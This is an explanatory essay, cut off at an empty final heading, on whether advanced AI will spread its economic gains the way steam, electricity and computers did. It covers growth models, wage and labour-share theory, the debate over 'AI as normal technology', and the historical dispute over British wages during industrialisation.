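# Whether advanced AI breaks the positive-sum pattern of general-purpose technologies

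## What it means to call a technology positive-sum

Steam power, electricity and computers each raised the total output of the economies that adopted them, and over the following decades most people there became better off than they would have been otherwise. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because nearly every industry can use them. Many people expect artificial intelligence to be another. If it is, a reasonable default is that AI will make the world richer and that, after a rough transition, most people and countries will get some of the gains. Others think AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that break this pattern: it may replace workers rather than equip them as earlier machines did, give one country a lead that no other can close, or compete for resources itself.

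Much public talk about AI treats it as a contest. When President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China for a 25% fee, critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security. Babic and Wong (2026) cite the episode as an example of a common zero-sum framing, and they call the phrase "AI race" a misnomer. Part of the dispute depends on facts that nobody has yet. A surprising amount of it arises because people use "positive-sum" to mean several different things, and a few definitions help with that part.

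### Totals, losers and compensation

The term "positive-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, distinguished zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, from all other games. For example, two neighbouring villages, A and B, can each trade with the other or raid it. The first number in each cell of the table is A's gain or loss compared with having no contact, and the second is B's.

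| | B trades | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | +3, +3 (total +6) | −4, +4 (total 0) |
| **A raids** | +4, −4 (total 0) | −2, −2 (total −4) |

If two villages trade with each other, the outcome is positive-sum, meaning total gains exceed total losses. If only one raids the other, goods change hands and the total stays at zero. If both raid, the fighting destroys things and the outcome is negative-sum. In chess, every outcome adds up to zero.

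Nothing guarantees that both villages will trade. Whatever B does, A does better by raiding: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B trades, and −2 instead of −4 if B raids. The same is true for B, so if both villages reason this way, they raid each other and lose four points in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the general form of this game: a player gets the highest payoff by cheating a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual cheating, then cooperating alone. A new technology can increase the gains from trade and still leave both villages poorer if it makes raids more tempting or more destructive.

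A change with a positive total can also leave some parties worse off. If the top-left cell read +7, −1, the total would still be +6, but B would lose. Economists use a stricter term, Pareto improvement, for a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Hardly any large change meets that standard, so they also use a looser one, the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do.

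Suppose ten tailors in a town sell 10,000 shirts a year at $30 each. Cloth costs them $10 a shirt, so each tailor earns $20,000 a year. Then someone buys a machine that makes the same shirts for $15 each, including cloth, and sells them at $20. Buyers save $100,000 a year and the machine's owner earns $50,000. The tailors find other work at $12,000 each, so together they lose $80,000. The town is $70,000 a year better off, so the machine passes the compensation test, but it is a Pareto improvement only if someone actually compensates the tailors for their losses.

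The owner's whole profit would not cover the tailors' loss, so at least $30,000 of their compensation would have to come from people who buy shirts, which in practice means a tax. If those buyers live abroad, the tailors' own government has no easy way to tax them. The test also counts a dollar lost by a tailor the same as a dollar saved by a rich customer, so passing it shows that the total has grown but very little else.

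### Four claims inside one assumption

Earlier technologies had losers too, so a sensible defender of the positive-sum assumption does not promise a Pareto improvement at every step. The assumption is that a major new technology enlarges total output and that most parties end up better off than without it. That packs together four claims:

- Total output grows.
- Workers share in the growth.
- Firms and countries that start behind catch up.
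- People as a whole gain relative to any other agents in the economy.

Growth in output, gains for workers and gains across countries don't guarantee one another. Output could double while all the gains go to the owners of machines. Workers in the leading country could prosper while countries without their own AI permanently lose their export industries. Even growth in output is less certain than it looks, because a society can spend new capacity on efforts that cancel out, as when two litigants each hire a bigger legal team and the verdict stays the same.

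The claim about people and other agents sounds odd because until now it has been true by default. People have earned, owned and spent everything, either directly or through the firms and governments they run. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps with little human direction. If such agents came to hold resources and bid for more, people would have to ask for the first time how much of the world's income goes to human beings.

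Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another. A chart of rising national income shows that total output grew but not whether wages did, and a rise in average wages in California is little evidence about Kenya.

### The economic ideas behind the claims

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology, which has three traits: many industries use it, it has a built-in potential to keep improving, and its improvement makes research in the industries that use it more productive. For example, a better electric motor makes it more worthwhile to invent a better washing machine. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used these traits as criteria to compare electrification and information technology. They found that electrification spread more widely, while information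 technology had a clear lead in improving and in prompting new inventions. A technology can therefore qualify without scoring equally on every trait. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology gives good reason to expect higher output, but none of the traits concerns who gains, so the rest of the positive-sum assumption needs separate arguments.

For workers, the usual measure is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work. It can move in the opposite direction from the level of pay. If national income rises from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80, so they are richer but worse off relative to owners. If the share falls to 25% instead, their income drops to 50, and they are poorer even though national income has doubled. People who say that workers "share in the growth" do not always make clear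 which of these outcomes they would count as a failure.

What moves the labour share depends a good deal on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. For machines and workers it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{\% rise in machines used per worker}}{\text{\% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages}}$$

If machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2, firms use roughly 20% more machines per worker. Their spending on machines then rises by about 10% relative to their wage bill, so the labour share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more machines per worker, so spending on machines falls relative to wages and the labour share rises. At an elasticity of 1, the labour share doesn't change. The elasticity is near zero for trucks that each need one driver, since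 a cheaper truck is no use without somebody to drive it. It is very high for self-driving trucks, because no employer will pay a driver more than the machine costs.

A fixed factor is an input, such as land, whose supply cannot grow when demand for it rises, so its price rises instead. Owners of fixed factors therefore collect part of the gains from growth they did nothing to create, and people who have to rent can end up worse off even while most other goods get cheaper.

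Ideas, unlike loaves of bread, can be used by any number of people at once. Economists call such goods non-rival. Wright (2003), in *Technology and Interdependence*, a lecture that survives in Peter Chou's notes, said of information that "you can give it away and still keep it". This is probably the best general reason to expect laggards to catch up, because a country can adopt an invention without paying again for its discovery, although secrecy and patents hinder this. AI is only partly non-rival. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost, but running each copy takes chips and electricity that nobody else can use at the same time.

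### Wright's argument, and what he made of AI

The lecturer was Robert Wright, an American journalist. His book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (2000) makes the most sweeping case for expecting mutual gains from technology. Its introduction, which he republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (Wright, 2001), describes a sequence that he traces back at least 15,000 years. New technologies allow richer kinds of interaction in which both sides can gain, and social structures then evolve to turn these potential gains into actual ones. In the two-village example, technology changes the numbers in the table, and institutions steer both players towards the top-left cell. Wright's examples in the 2003 lecture include governments that protected traders from thieves, the Hanseatic League of German merchant towns that fought off pirates, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries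 agreed to protect the ozone layer.

Wright hedged the thesis from the beginning. He wrote that non-zero-sum games can end with both sides losing, and that the powerful often exploit the weak. He claimed that mutual benefit outweighs parasitism "on balance, over the long run", but allowed that "we could blow up the world" first. His argument therefore supports the positive-sum assumption only if there is enough time and institutions actually form. It does not imply that any particular generation of workers will benefit. The players in the human history he surveys are all human, so that record cannot establish how people would fare alongside other agents.

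Wright's writing on AI keeps the framework but emphasizes shared dangers over shared gains. In Wright (2023), *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, he called a cold war between the two AI superpowers "a recipe for apocalypse". His book *The God Test* (Simon & Schuster) followed in June 2026. In its opening chapter, which the publisher has put online, he maintains that AI's upside can greatly outweigh its downside, but only after "a big reorientation of human thought". In a conversation with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*), he left open whether people could have a "win-win relationship" with a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He was surer that job losses would cause a jolt, because many people would have to look for work at roughly the same time, even if everyone who lost a job found another.

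The part of Wright's case closest to game theory concerns the race between the United States and China. If both governments believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, whichever is slightly behind has a reason to attack before the leader gets there. Wright takes this point from a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author, and he stresses that the danger exists whether or not the belief is true. He therefore calls the idea of an existential race with China, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, a "suicidal ideology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*). In July 2026, in the NonZero Newsletter's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, Wright argued that threats from uncontrolled AI cross borders so readily that no country can protect itself by national policy alone. He welcomed support from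 Jeremie Harris, a policy analyst and China hawk who had come to think a treaty might be necessary. Harris argued more narrowly that the United States can safely take its time testing its own models only if something stops China from racing ahead in the meantime.

A review of *The God Test* in The New Republic dismisses Wright's idea that evolution has a direction as "nonsense" and treats AI as a tool like any other. Biologists may well agree about evolution, but one can expect AI to spread its economic gains without believing that evolution has a direction. The review's stronger objection is that eighty years of nuclear threat have made humanity "neither wiser nor more cooperative". This is an overstatement, because Washington and Moscow signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. But those were limited deals between adversaries, and Wright himself thinks limited deals will not be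 enough for AI. His argument is weakest where it moves from a common danger to institutions capable of handling it, and the history he relies on only partly supports that step.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

Some of the disagreement about AI's gains comes from people picturing AI differently. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, sorted these pictures into three perspectives in *AI Governance* (2020).

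The general-purpose-technology perspective groups AI with steam power, electricity and computers. Dafoe judged it the closest of his three perspectives to the view of most economists and policy analysts. It allows for serious harm, though it is easily mistaken for the optimistic perspective. Dafoe writes that even "mundane" AI might sharply reduce labour's share of income, concentrate markets in fewer firms, shift military power and make repression easier. He compares it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, harms that cannot sensibly be blamed on any one person. A technology can fit the historical pattern in full and still cause such diffuse harm.

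In the ecology perspective, the world fills up with many different AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations. Here the claim that people gain relative to other agents is no longer trivial. Dafoe's example is *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machine agents displace biological humans from the economy without conquering them. The machines then live in a Malthusian state, their numbers growing until each earns barely enough to keep running. The engineer Eric Drexler offers a milder version, with many superhuman but narrow services and no general agent. Dafoe also worries that when a human value, such as privacy or relative equality, trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives everyone a reason to sacrifice it, even though total output could rise throughout.

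The superintelligence perspective focuses on one or a few systems vastly more capable than any person. It suits scenarios of very fast progress, and it makes who builds such a system first look decisive. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to neglect safety, so the race can go badly for the winner too. If it goes well, someone still has to decide how to share what Dafoe calls the "bounty".

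Dafoe says the perspectives are "not mutually exclusive". He argues that someone mainly worried about superintelligence still needs the general-purpose-technology view to anticipate the economy and politics in which a superintelligence would appear. The same person can believe both that the comparison with electricity fits the AI of 2026 and that it will stop fitting once machines can do every task a person can.

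## The view that AI will share its gains as earlier technologies did

The case for expecting AI's gains to spread draws on economic theory as well as history. Economists have explained why a general-purpose technology should enrich the industries that use it, why buyers get most of the savings, and why wages usually rise. These mechanisms are not specific to steam or electricity, so they should work for AI too if it meets the conditions they depend on.

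### Why sectors gain from each other's inventions

In their 1995 paper defining general-purpose technologies, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also modeled how such technologies spread. An inventing sector decides how much to spend on improving the technology, and the sectors that use it decide how much to spend on finding new uses for it. Semiconductors were their main example. Better chips lead to new computers, which enlarge the market for better chips, so each side gains when the other innovates. But because part of the benefit of each side's spending goes to the other, both invest too little, and all the sectors would gain if they could agree to invest more.

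Suppose an AI developer takes $z$ steps to improve a diagnostic model, and a chain of hospitals takes $t$ steps to reorganise its clinics around the model. In millions of dollars, their combined efforts are worth

$$V = 6z + 6t + zt$$

The two sides split this value equally through the price of the model. The developer pays $z^2$ for its steps and the hospitals pay $t^2$ for theirs, so each step costs more than the one before. The last term in the formula makes the two sides' efforts complementary. An extra step by the developer is worth $6 + t$, which rises as the hospitals take more steps.

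The developer keeps half of what an extra step creates. It stops where that half, $(6 + t)/2$, equals the cost of another step, $2z$, and the hospitals follow the same rule. Both stop after 2 steps. Their efforts are then worth 28, so each side gets 14, pays 4 and gains 10. If they chose the number of steps that maximized their combined gain, each would take 6 steps, get 54, pay 36 and gain 18. The table lists the developer's gain first.

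| | Hospitals take 2 steps | Hospitals take 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes 2 steps** | +10, +10 (total +20) | +26, −6 (total +20) |
| **Developer takes 6 steps** | −6, +26 (total +20) | +18, +18 (total +36) |

Each side does better by stopping at 2 while the other goes on to 6, much as each village in the earlier example does better by raiding. But villages that fail to cooperate end up poorer than if they had never met, whereas the developer and the hospitals still clear $10 million each. Bad coordination here reduces the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss, which is a good reason to be fairly relaxed about technologies of this kind.

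More users improve the outcome further. If a chain of banks adopts the same model on the same terms, the developer can sell every improvement twice, so it takes about 4.3 steps. The hospitals respond by taking about 2.6, and their net gain rises from $10 million to about $19.5 million, although nothing about medicine has changed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe this in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* as a feedback loop that pushes against diminishing returns to innovation. Each user would still like the others to pay for the improvements, so investment remains too low. A large early buyer can help, as the American military did with semiconductors.

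The equal split is only an assumption, and the players in the example are whole sectors, so a hospital chain could make its $19.5 million by dismissing half its radiographers. Trajtenberg did not infer from the model that everybody gains. In *AI as the next GPT* (Trajtenberg, 2017), where GPT means general-purpose technology, he wrote that people today owe their living standards to "the broken backs of those that paved the way". He reported a prevailing view that AI would displace more workers than earlier technologies, because it could also do most of the new tasks that appeared. He wanted governments to favour inventions that enhance what people can do over those that replace them.

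### Why the gains arrive late

The hospitals' steps matter as much as the developer's and are usually slower. Economists call these steps co-invention, meaning the new procedures, skills and organisation that make a technology useful. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Dranove and co-authors on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Those without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit.

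In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) used such delays to explain why productivity growth had slowed while AI was making striking progress. Growth in American output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016, and 28 of 29 other countries had slowed too. They also considered whether the hopes for AI were false, whether the statistics missed the gains, and whether a few firms were capturing the gains and wasting much of them in competing to do so. They found some merit in each of these explanations but judged delay the most likely.

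Co-invention can even make productivity appear to fall. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output drops to $9 million but the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The statistics don't count the new procedures as output, because the firm doesn't sell them. Three years later all 100 workers are back in production and make goods worth $12 million a year. Measured productivity is now 20% higher than at the start, and part of that rise is the return on the unrecorded investment in redesign. In 2021 the same three economists found this dip and recovery, the "productivity J-curve", in data on firms that had invested in information technology.

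The J-curve is a reasonable answer to anyone who takes a few flat years as proof that AI has failed. It is also a dangerously convenient one, because a technology at the bottom of a J-curve looks just like one that disappoints. Anyone who relies on it should give a date by which the rise must come. The economy also may not follow a single curve. In the model in Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, each sector that adopts the technology sets off its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence.

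How long the eventual rise lasts depends on the kind of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, with an example of each. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but once every workplace had good lighting, growth went back to its old rate. The electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, had a longer effect because engineers kept improving it and firms redesigned their factories around it. The microscope made research itself more productive, and such an invention can keep growth higher for as long as research continues.

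Over time the difference becomes large. Suppose output per hour normally grows by 1.5% a year. A light bulb that adds 10% over a decade raises growth to about 2.5% for ten years, before it returns to 1.5%. A microscope that permanently raises growth to 2% has added only about 5% after ten years, but it overtakes the light bulb after about twenty and has added 28% after fifty.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the traits of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence in 2025 was mixed. Call-centre staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive and programmers finished tasks almost 56% faster, but the consultancy McKinsey found that more than 80% of firms using the technology saw no tangible effect on their earnings. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that AI speeds up growth only if its contribution exceeds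 the fading effects of past information technology, which are already part of the growth trend.

### Why inventors keep so little

In the past, most of the gains from new technology have not gone to the inventors, though growth in the total does not guarantee this. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovating firms kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products.

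The gains from earlier technologies spread mostly through imitation. A firm that learns to make a $100 product for $80 can charge $99 and keep nearly the whole saving, until a rival copies the method and charges $95. The price then keeps falling towards $80. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Nordhaus's research, innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and their share shrinks from there.

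Nordhaus also considered the dot-com boom, when the value of "new economy" firms rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that a rise of about this size would make sense if those firms could keep 90% of the surplus they created, far more than the 2.2% that innovators had typically kept. The shares soon crashed. Very high valuations of AI companies likewise make sense only if the companies can be expected to create an enormous surplus or keep a much larger share of it than innovators usually have.

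Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of American business, ending in 2001, and may not hold for AI. An AI company whose rivals could not copy its models might keep far more. Even when competition passes the gains on to buyers, it may do little for workers. In the earlier shirt-making example, competition among machine owners would have cut prices further, but the tailors would have gained only cheaper shirts.

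### Why machines have usually raised wages

The usual argument about wages is that when a new technology makes machines more profitable, investors build more of them until the return falls back to the interest rate. The supply of workers cannot be expanded in the same way, so labour becomes the scarce input and employers bid up wages.

Herbert Simon gave a simple version of this argument in 1965, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recovered from a book that is now hard to find. He imagined an economy with a single good that people can either consume or use as capital. Grain is a convenient example, since people can eat it or plant it. If competition drives the price of a sack down to its cost, and that price is 1, then

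$$wa + (1 + r)b = 1$$

where $a$ is the days of work that go into a sack, $w$ is the daily wage in sacks, $b$ is the seed, and $r$ is the interest that farmers pay on the seed. The wage is whatever makes the two sides equal.

| Method | Days of work | Seed | Interest | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5% | 1.16 |
| Less work | 0.25 | 0.40 | 5% | 2.32 |
| Less seed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5% | 1.37 |
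| Less work, more seed | 0.25 | 0.60 | 5% | 1.48 |
| Less work, more seed, scarce capital | 0.25 | 0.60 | 25% | 1.00 |

A method that halves the labor needed per sack doubles the wage. Farmers compete for a fixed number of workers while seed stays available at the old price, so the whole saving goes to wages. The last row shows the one exception Simon allowed. If the new method needs more capital and savers do not provide enough, interest rates rise sharply and the owners of capital take the gain. With these numbers, workers lose at any interest rate above about 18%. Ben Moll, an economist who commented on the Digitopoly post, reported that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic.

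In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) extended the argument to an economy with many goods and many types of workers. They proved that a better technology raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even if they do, at least one type of worker must gain. If workers can move between occupations so freely that relative wages never change, every type gains.

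The proof is short when there is only one good and one type of worker. Wages are what remains of output after firms have paid for capital:

$$wL = F(L, K, \theta) - (r + \delta)K$$

Here $F$ is output after deducting materials, $L$ is the number of workers, $K$ is the stock of capital, $\theta$ is the state of technology, and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. A better technology raises output directly. It also leads firms to add machines, but the last machine they add earns exactly what it costs, so the new machines take nothing away from workers. Only the direct gain is left, and it all goes to wages:

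$$L\,\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

The results depend on these assumptions:

- In every industry, doubling all inputs doubles output, so no scarce input such as land holds production back.
- Firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant interest rate, and capital wears out at a constant rate.
- Perfect competition keeps prices equal to costs and pays each input what it adds to output.
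- Rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, so one price index fits everybody.
- The number of workers of each type does not change, except in the result about moving between occupations, and people will work for any wage above zero.
- New technology does not raise the cost of making anything at given wages and prices, and it lowers the cost of at least one good.
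- The comparison is between two settled states of the economy, with no transition and no continuing technical change.
- People remain scarce, because no machine can fully replace them.
- For the average wage only, investment goods do not become dearer relative to consumer goods.

Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. The result is also less misleading than many averages, since people without work count as earning zero instead of dropping out of the calculation. Still, the average wage can rise while most workers lose, and the labour share can fall if the stock of capital grows fast enough. Caselli and Manning note that a tax on the workers who gain could compensate those who lose, without any tax on robots, though they admit this may be politically difficult. They are a little more cautious in the abstract of the published article (Caselli and Manning 2019),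 where they call it "unlikely" that new technology lowers the wages of all workers.

### AI as normal technology

A comparison of two settled states leaves out the years in between, when people lose jobs and governments respond. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an influential account of those years. The two computer scientists, known for their criticism of AI hype, argue that AI will change the world at a pace that people and institutions set, and that it will remain a tool under human control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

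The argument about pace divides progress into stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent large language models, companies turn them into code editors, and individuals begin to make simple apps. Later still, people adapt their habits to software that anyone can tailor to their own needs. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in models does not change how the economy uses them equally suddenly. Narayanan expects the full effects to take decades, as they did when factories switched to electricity.

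The argument about control depends on distinguishing an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People can improve a system's capability without giving it more power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They predict that a growing part of people's jobs will be to work with AI and control it.

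Narayanan and Kapoor's later essays, which they list with short summaries in *At a glance*, mostly apply the framework to particular cases. In May 2025 they argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can, is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. In June 2026 they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and will not. In a February 2026 essay with Justin Curl, they argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. That conclusion fits slow diffusion well but is in tension with the idea that buyers can count on getting the savings.

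Narayanan restated the position in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". One possible discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He said he was not very worried about it, and in August he and Kapoor argued that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Their early evidence came from two case studies, a weak basis for ruling out a sharp break when capabilities change from month to month.

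A technology can spread slowly and still enrich only a few people, so slow diffusion supports the positive-sum assumption only indirectly. It gives workers time to retrain, rivals time to copy the technology, and legislatures time to write the rules that Wright's argument also needs. The prediction about control is incomplete too, because work supervising AI can support wages only if there is enough of it. If one person can oversee a thousand AI agents, a firm needs few supervisors. Competition also gives firms a reason to cut supervision wherever it slows them down.

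*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection. The post interprets Narayanan as allowing for gradual progress over the next few decades to AGI, or something close to it, with systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, "normal" describes only the pace of change. Workers would have longer to prepare, but the economic conditions that raised wages in the past would still eventually disappear.

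### Which assumptions would have to fail

Some failures would weaken the case without destroying it. If displaced workers need fifteen years to find comparable jobs, the results about settled states may be true but offer little comfort. Trajtenberg worried about people who lose their jobs for good in their fifties, with another 25 to 30 years to live. Such a failure would harm a generation, though better insurance or retraining could reduce the damage.

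A shortage of capital would do more harm. If interest rates rise as firms compete to build data centres and robots, the owners of existing capital gain at workers' expense. The Bank of England's slides on *The Labour Market Impact* note that workers would then suffer from too little investment, not too much. Average wages can fall even at a constant interest rate. In Caselli and Manning's example, this can happen when new technology improves only the production of consumer goods and makes machines much more valuable there, while nobody gets better at building machines. AI might resemble that example if it transformed office work, law and entertainment much faster than it cut the cost of chip factories and power stations.

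Competition matters to both buyers and workers. The result that some workers must gain still holds if profit margins are steady, but wages can fall if new technology lets firms widen their margins. Wider margins would also undo the pattern Nordhaus found. If two or three companies sold AI that nobody else could match, they could keep the savings that buyers used to receive. And if those companies were all in one country, other countries could no longer expect to catch up by copying.

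The case for higher wages depends above all on human work remaining scarce. Something else in fixed supply could become the main bottleneck instead. If robots needed a rare mineral, for example, its owners might collect the gains. Caselli and Manning also consider robots that are identical to people or better. Firms could then produce labour like any other good, and wages would eventually settle at zero. With perfect competition, all prices would also fall to zero, a condition they call "total abundance". An economy could not reach that point instantly, and their method cannot describe the transition. Total output could still grow enormously, and people who owned shares or received public payments could do very well, but those with only their work to sell would need some other claim on the gains.

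## Who gained and who lost from steam, electricity and computers

Human labor stayed scarce as steam, electricity and computers spread, so in theory all three should eventually have made most people richer. They did in the countries that adopted them early. But the gains in output were smaller and came later than one might expect from such famous inventions, and some of the people who lost out never recovered.

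### How much each technology added

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) found in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that steam, electricity and computers all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for the first two.

Economic historians estimate such effects by growth accounting. They credit steam, for instance, with the extra output that workers produced because they had more steam power, plus any gain in the efficiency of producing that power:

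$$\text{steam's contribution} = \alpha\, g_K + \phi\, g_A$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, $g_K$ is the growth of steam capital per worker, $\phi$ is the steam sector's output relative to national income, and $g_A$ is the growth of its efficiency. In Britain in 1830, $\alpha$ was 0.4% and $\phi$ was 1.7%. Because the sector was so small, steam would have added only about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth even if steam capital per worker had grown by 5% a year and efficiency by 2%.

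The table gives the estimates from Crafts and Woltjer (2021), *Growth accounting in economic history*. The last column compounds the annual figures over each period.

| Technology | Period | Added to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) | Added over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 | 1% |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 | 13% |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 13% |
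| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 2% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14 to 0.37 | 1% to 4% |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 17% |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 14% |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 5% |

Early steam engines burned so much coal that few businesses could use them profitably, and efficient high-pressure engines became common only in the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam therefore had its greatest effect nearly a hundred years after James Watt's 1769 patent. The higher figure for electricity in the 1920s includes an estimate of what firms gained by redesigning factories around electric motors. Computers raised productivity much faster, adding slightly more in nine years than steam had in forty. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that AI will probably raise productivity sooner than the earlier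 technologies did, though perhaps not as spectacularly as enthusiasts expect.

Crafts and Woltjer report that electricity, the combustion engine, chemicals and modern communications together contributed 38% of the growth in American efficiency between 1899 and 1941, which is less than half. Predictions about AI that assume electricity produced the prosperity of the twentieth century therefore start from too high an estimate of electricity's effect.

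### The dispute over British wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, largely agreed with him. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

Allen's explanation resembles the exception Simon allowed in his grain economy, where capital is scarce and its owners take the gain. New machinery raised the demand for capital. In Allen's model only people with property save, so at first there was too little capital to meet that demand, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Those profits paid for more machinery. Once investment caught up with the technology, wages began to rise in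 line with output. On this account, the pause in wage growth came mainly from the way the economy grew, rather than from bad harvests or the wars against Napoleon.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the size of the gap and its meaning. He says the same method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%, and newer data give 38%. His more important objection is that a worker's standard of living depends on the prices of what workers buy, while labour's share of income depends on the prices of what they make.

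Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth that sell for a shilling each, earns 60 shillings and spends it all on food. Thirty years later, a worker makes 150 yards that sell for 0.8 shillings each and earns 72 shillings. If food costs the same as before, the worker can buy only 20% more of it, although output has risen by 50%. The rest of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, through its lower price. The employer has not taken it, because the worker still gets 60% of the 120 shillings the cloth sells for.

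Many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. A given quantity of British exports bought nearly 80% more imports in 1801 than in 1840. When Crafts measured wages against the prices of British output, the fall in labour's share after 1800 disappeared.

| Labour share of British national income | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% |
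| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Allen had anticipated the objection about prices. Using the money values of the time, he found a smaller fall in workers' share of income, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But his later research, based on tables from the period showing who earned what, put the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts seems to have the better case on the division of income. He finds that profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

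The two are closer on living standards. By Crafts's figures, what workers could buy with their earnings rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840, or about a third of a percent a year, while output per worker rose by 44%. Other historians are more optimistic. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) used payments to workers on annual contracts and concluded that earlier series understate incomes in this period. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

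Whether slow wage growth counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could have supported at constant wages. Crafts estimates that in the earlier economy such an increase would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by 12%. The comparison works only if industry did not cause the population boom, and Crafts and Mills, in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, attribute much of the boom to outside shocks. The comparison therefore gives some support to the positive-sum assumption.

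Crafts concludes that Britain's early industrial period is not a precedent for a general-purpose technology harming living standards. Steam had little effect on productivity before 1830, so it cannot have caused the slow wage growth of the preceding decades. Yet Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, warn that AI could repeat a period from 1790 to 1830 when wages stagnated and output per worker "increased rapidly". Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by only 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830. His argument also weakens optimistic comparisons with the period, because if Britain had no fast technological shock then, its workers' experience is poor evidence that workers can come through one.

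### Spinning machines, power looms and bargaining power

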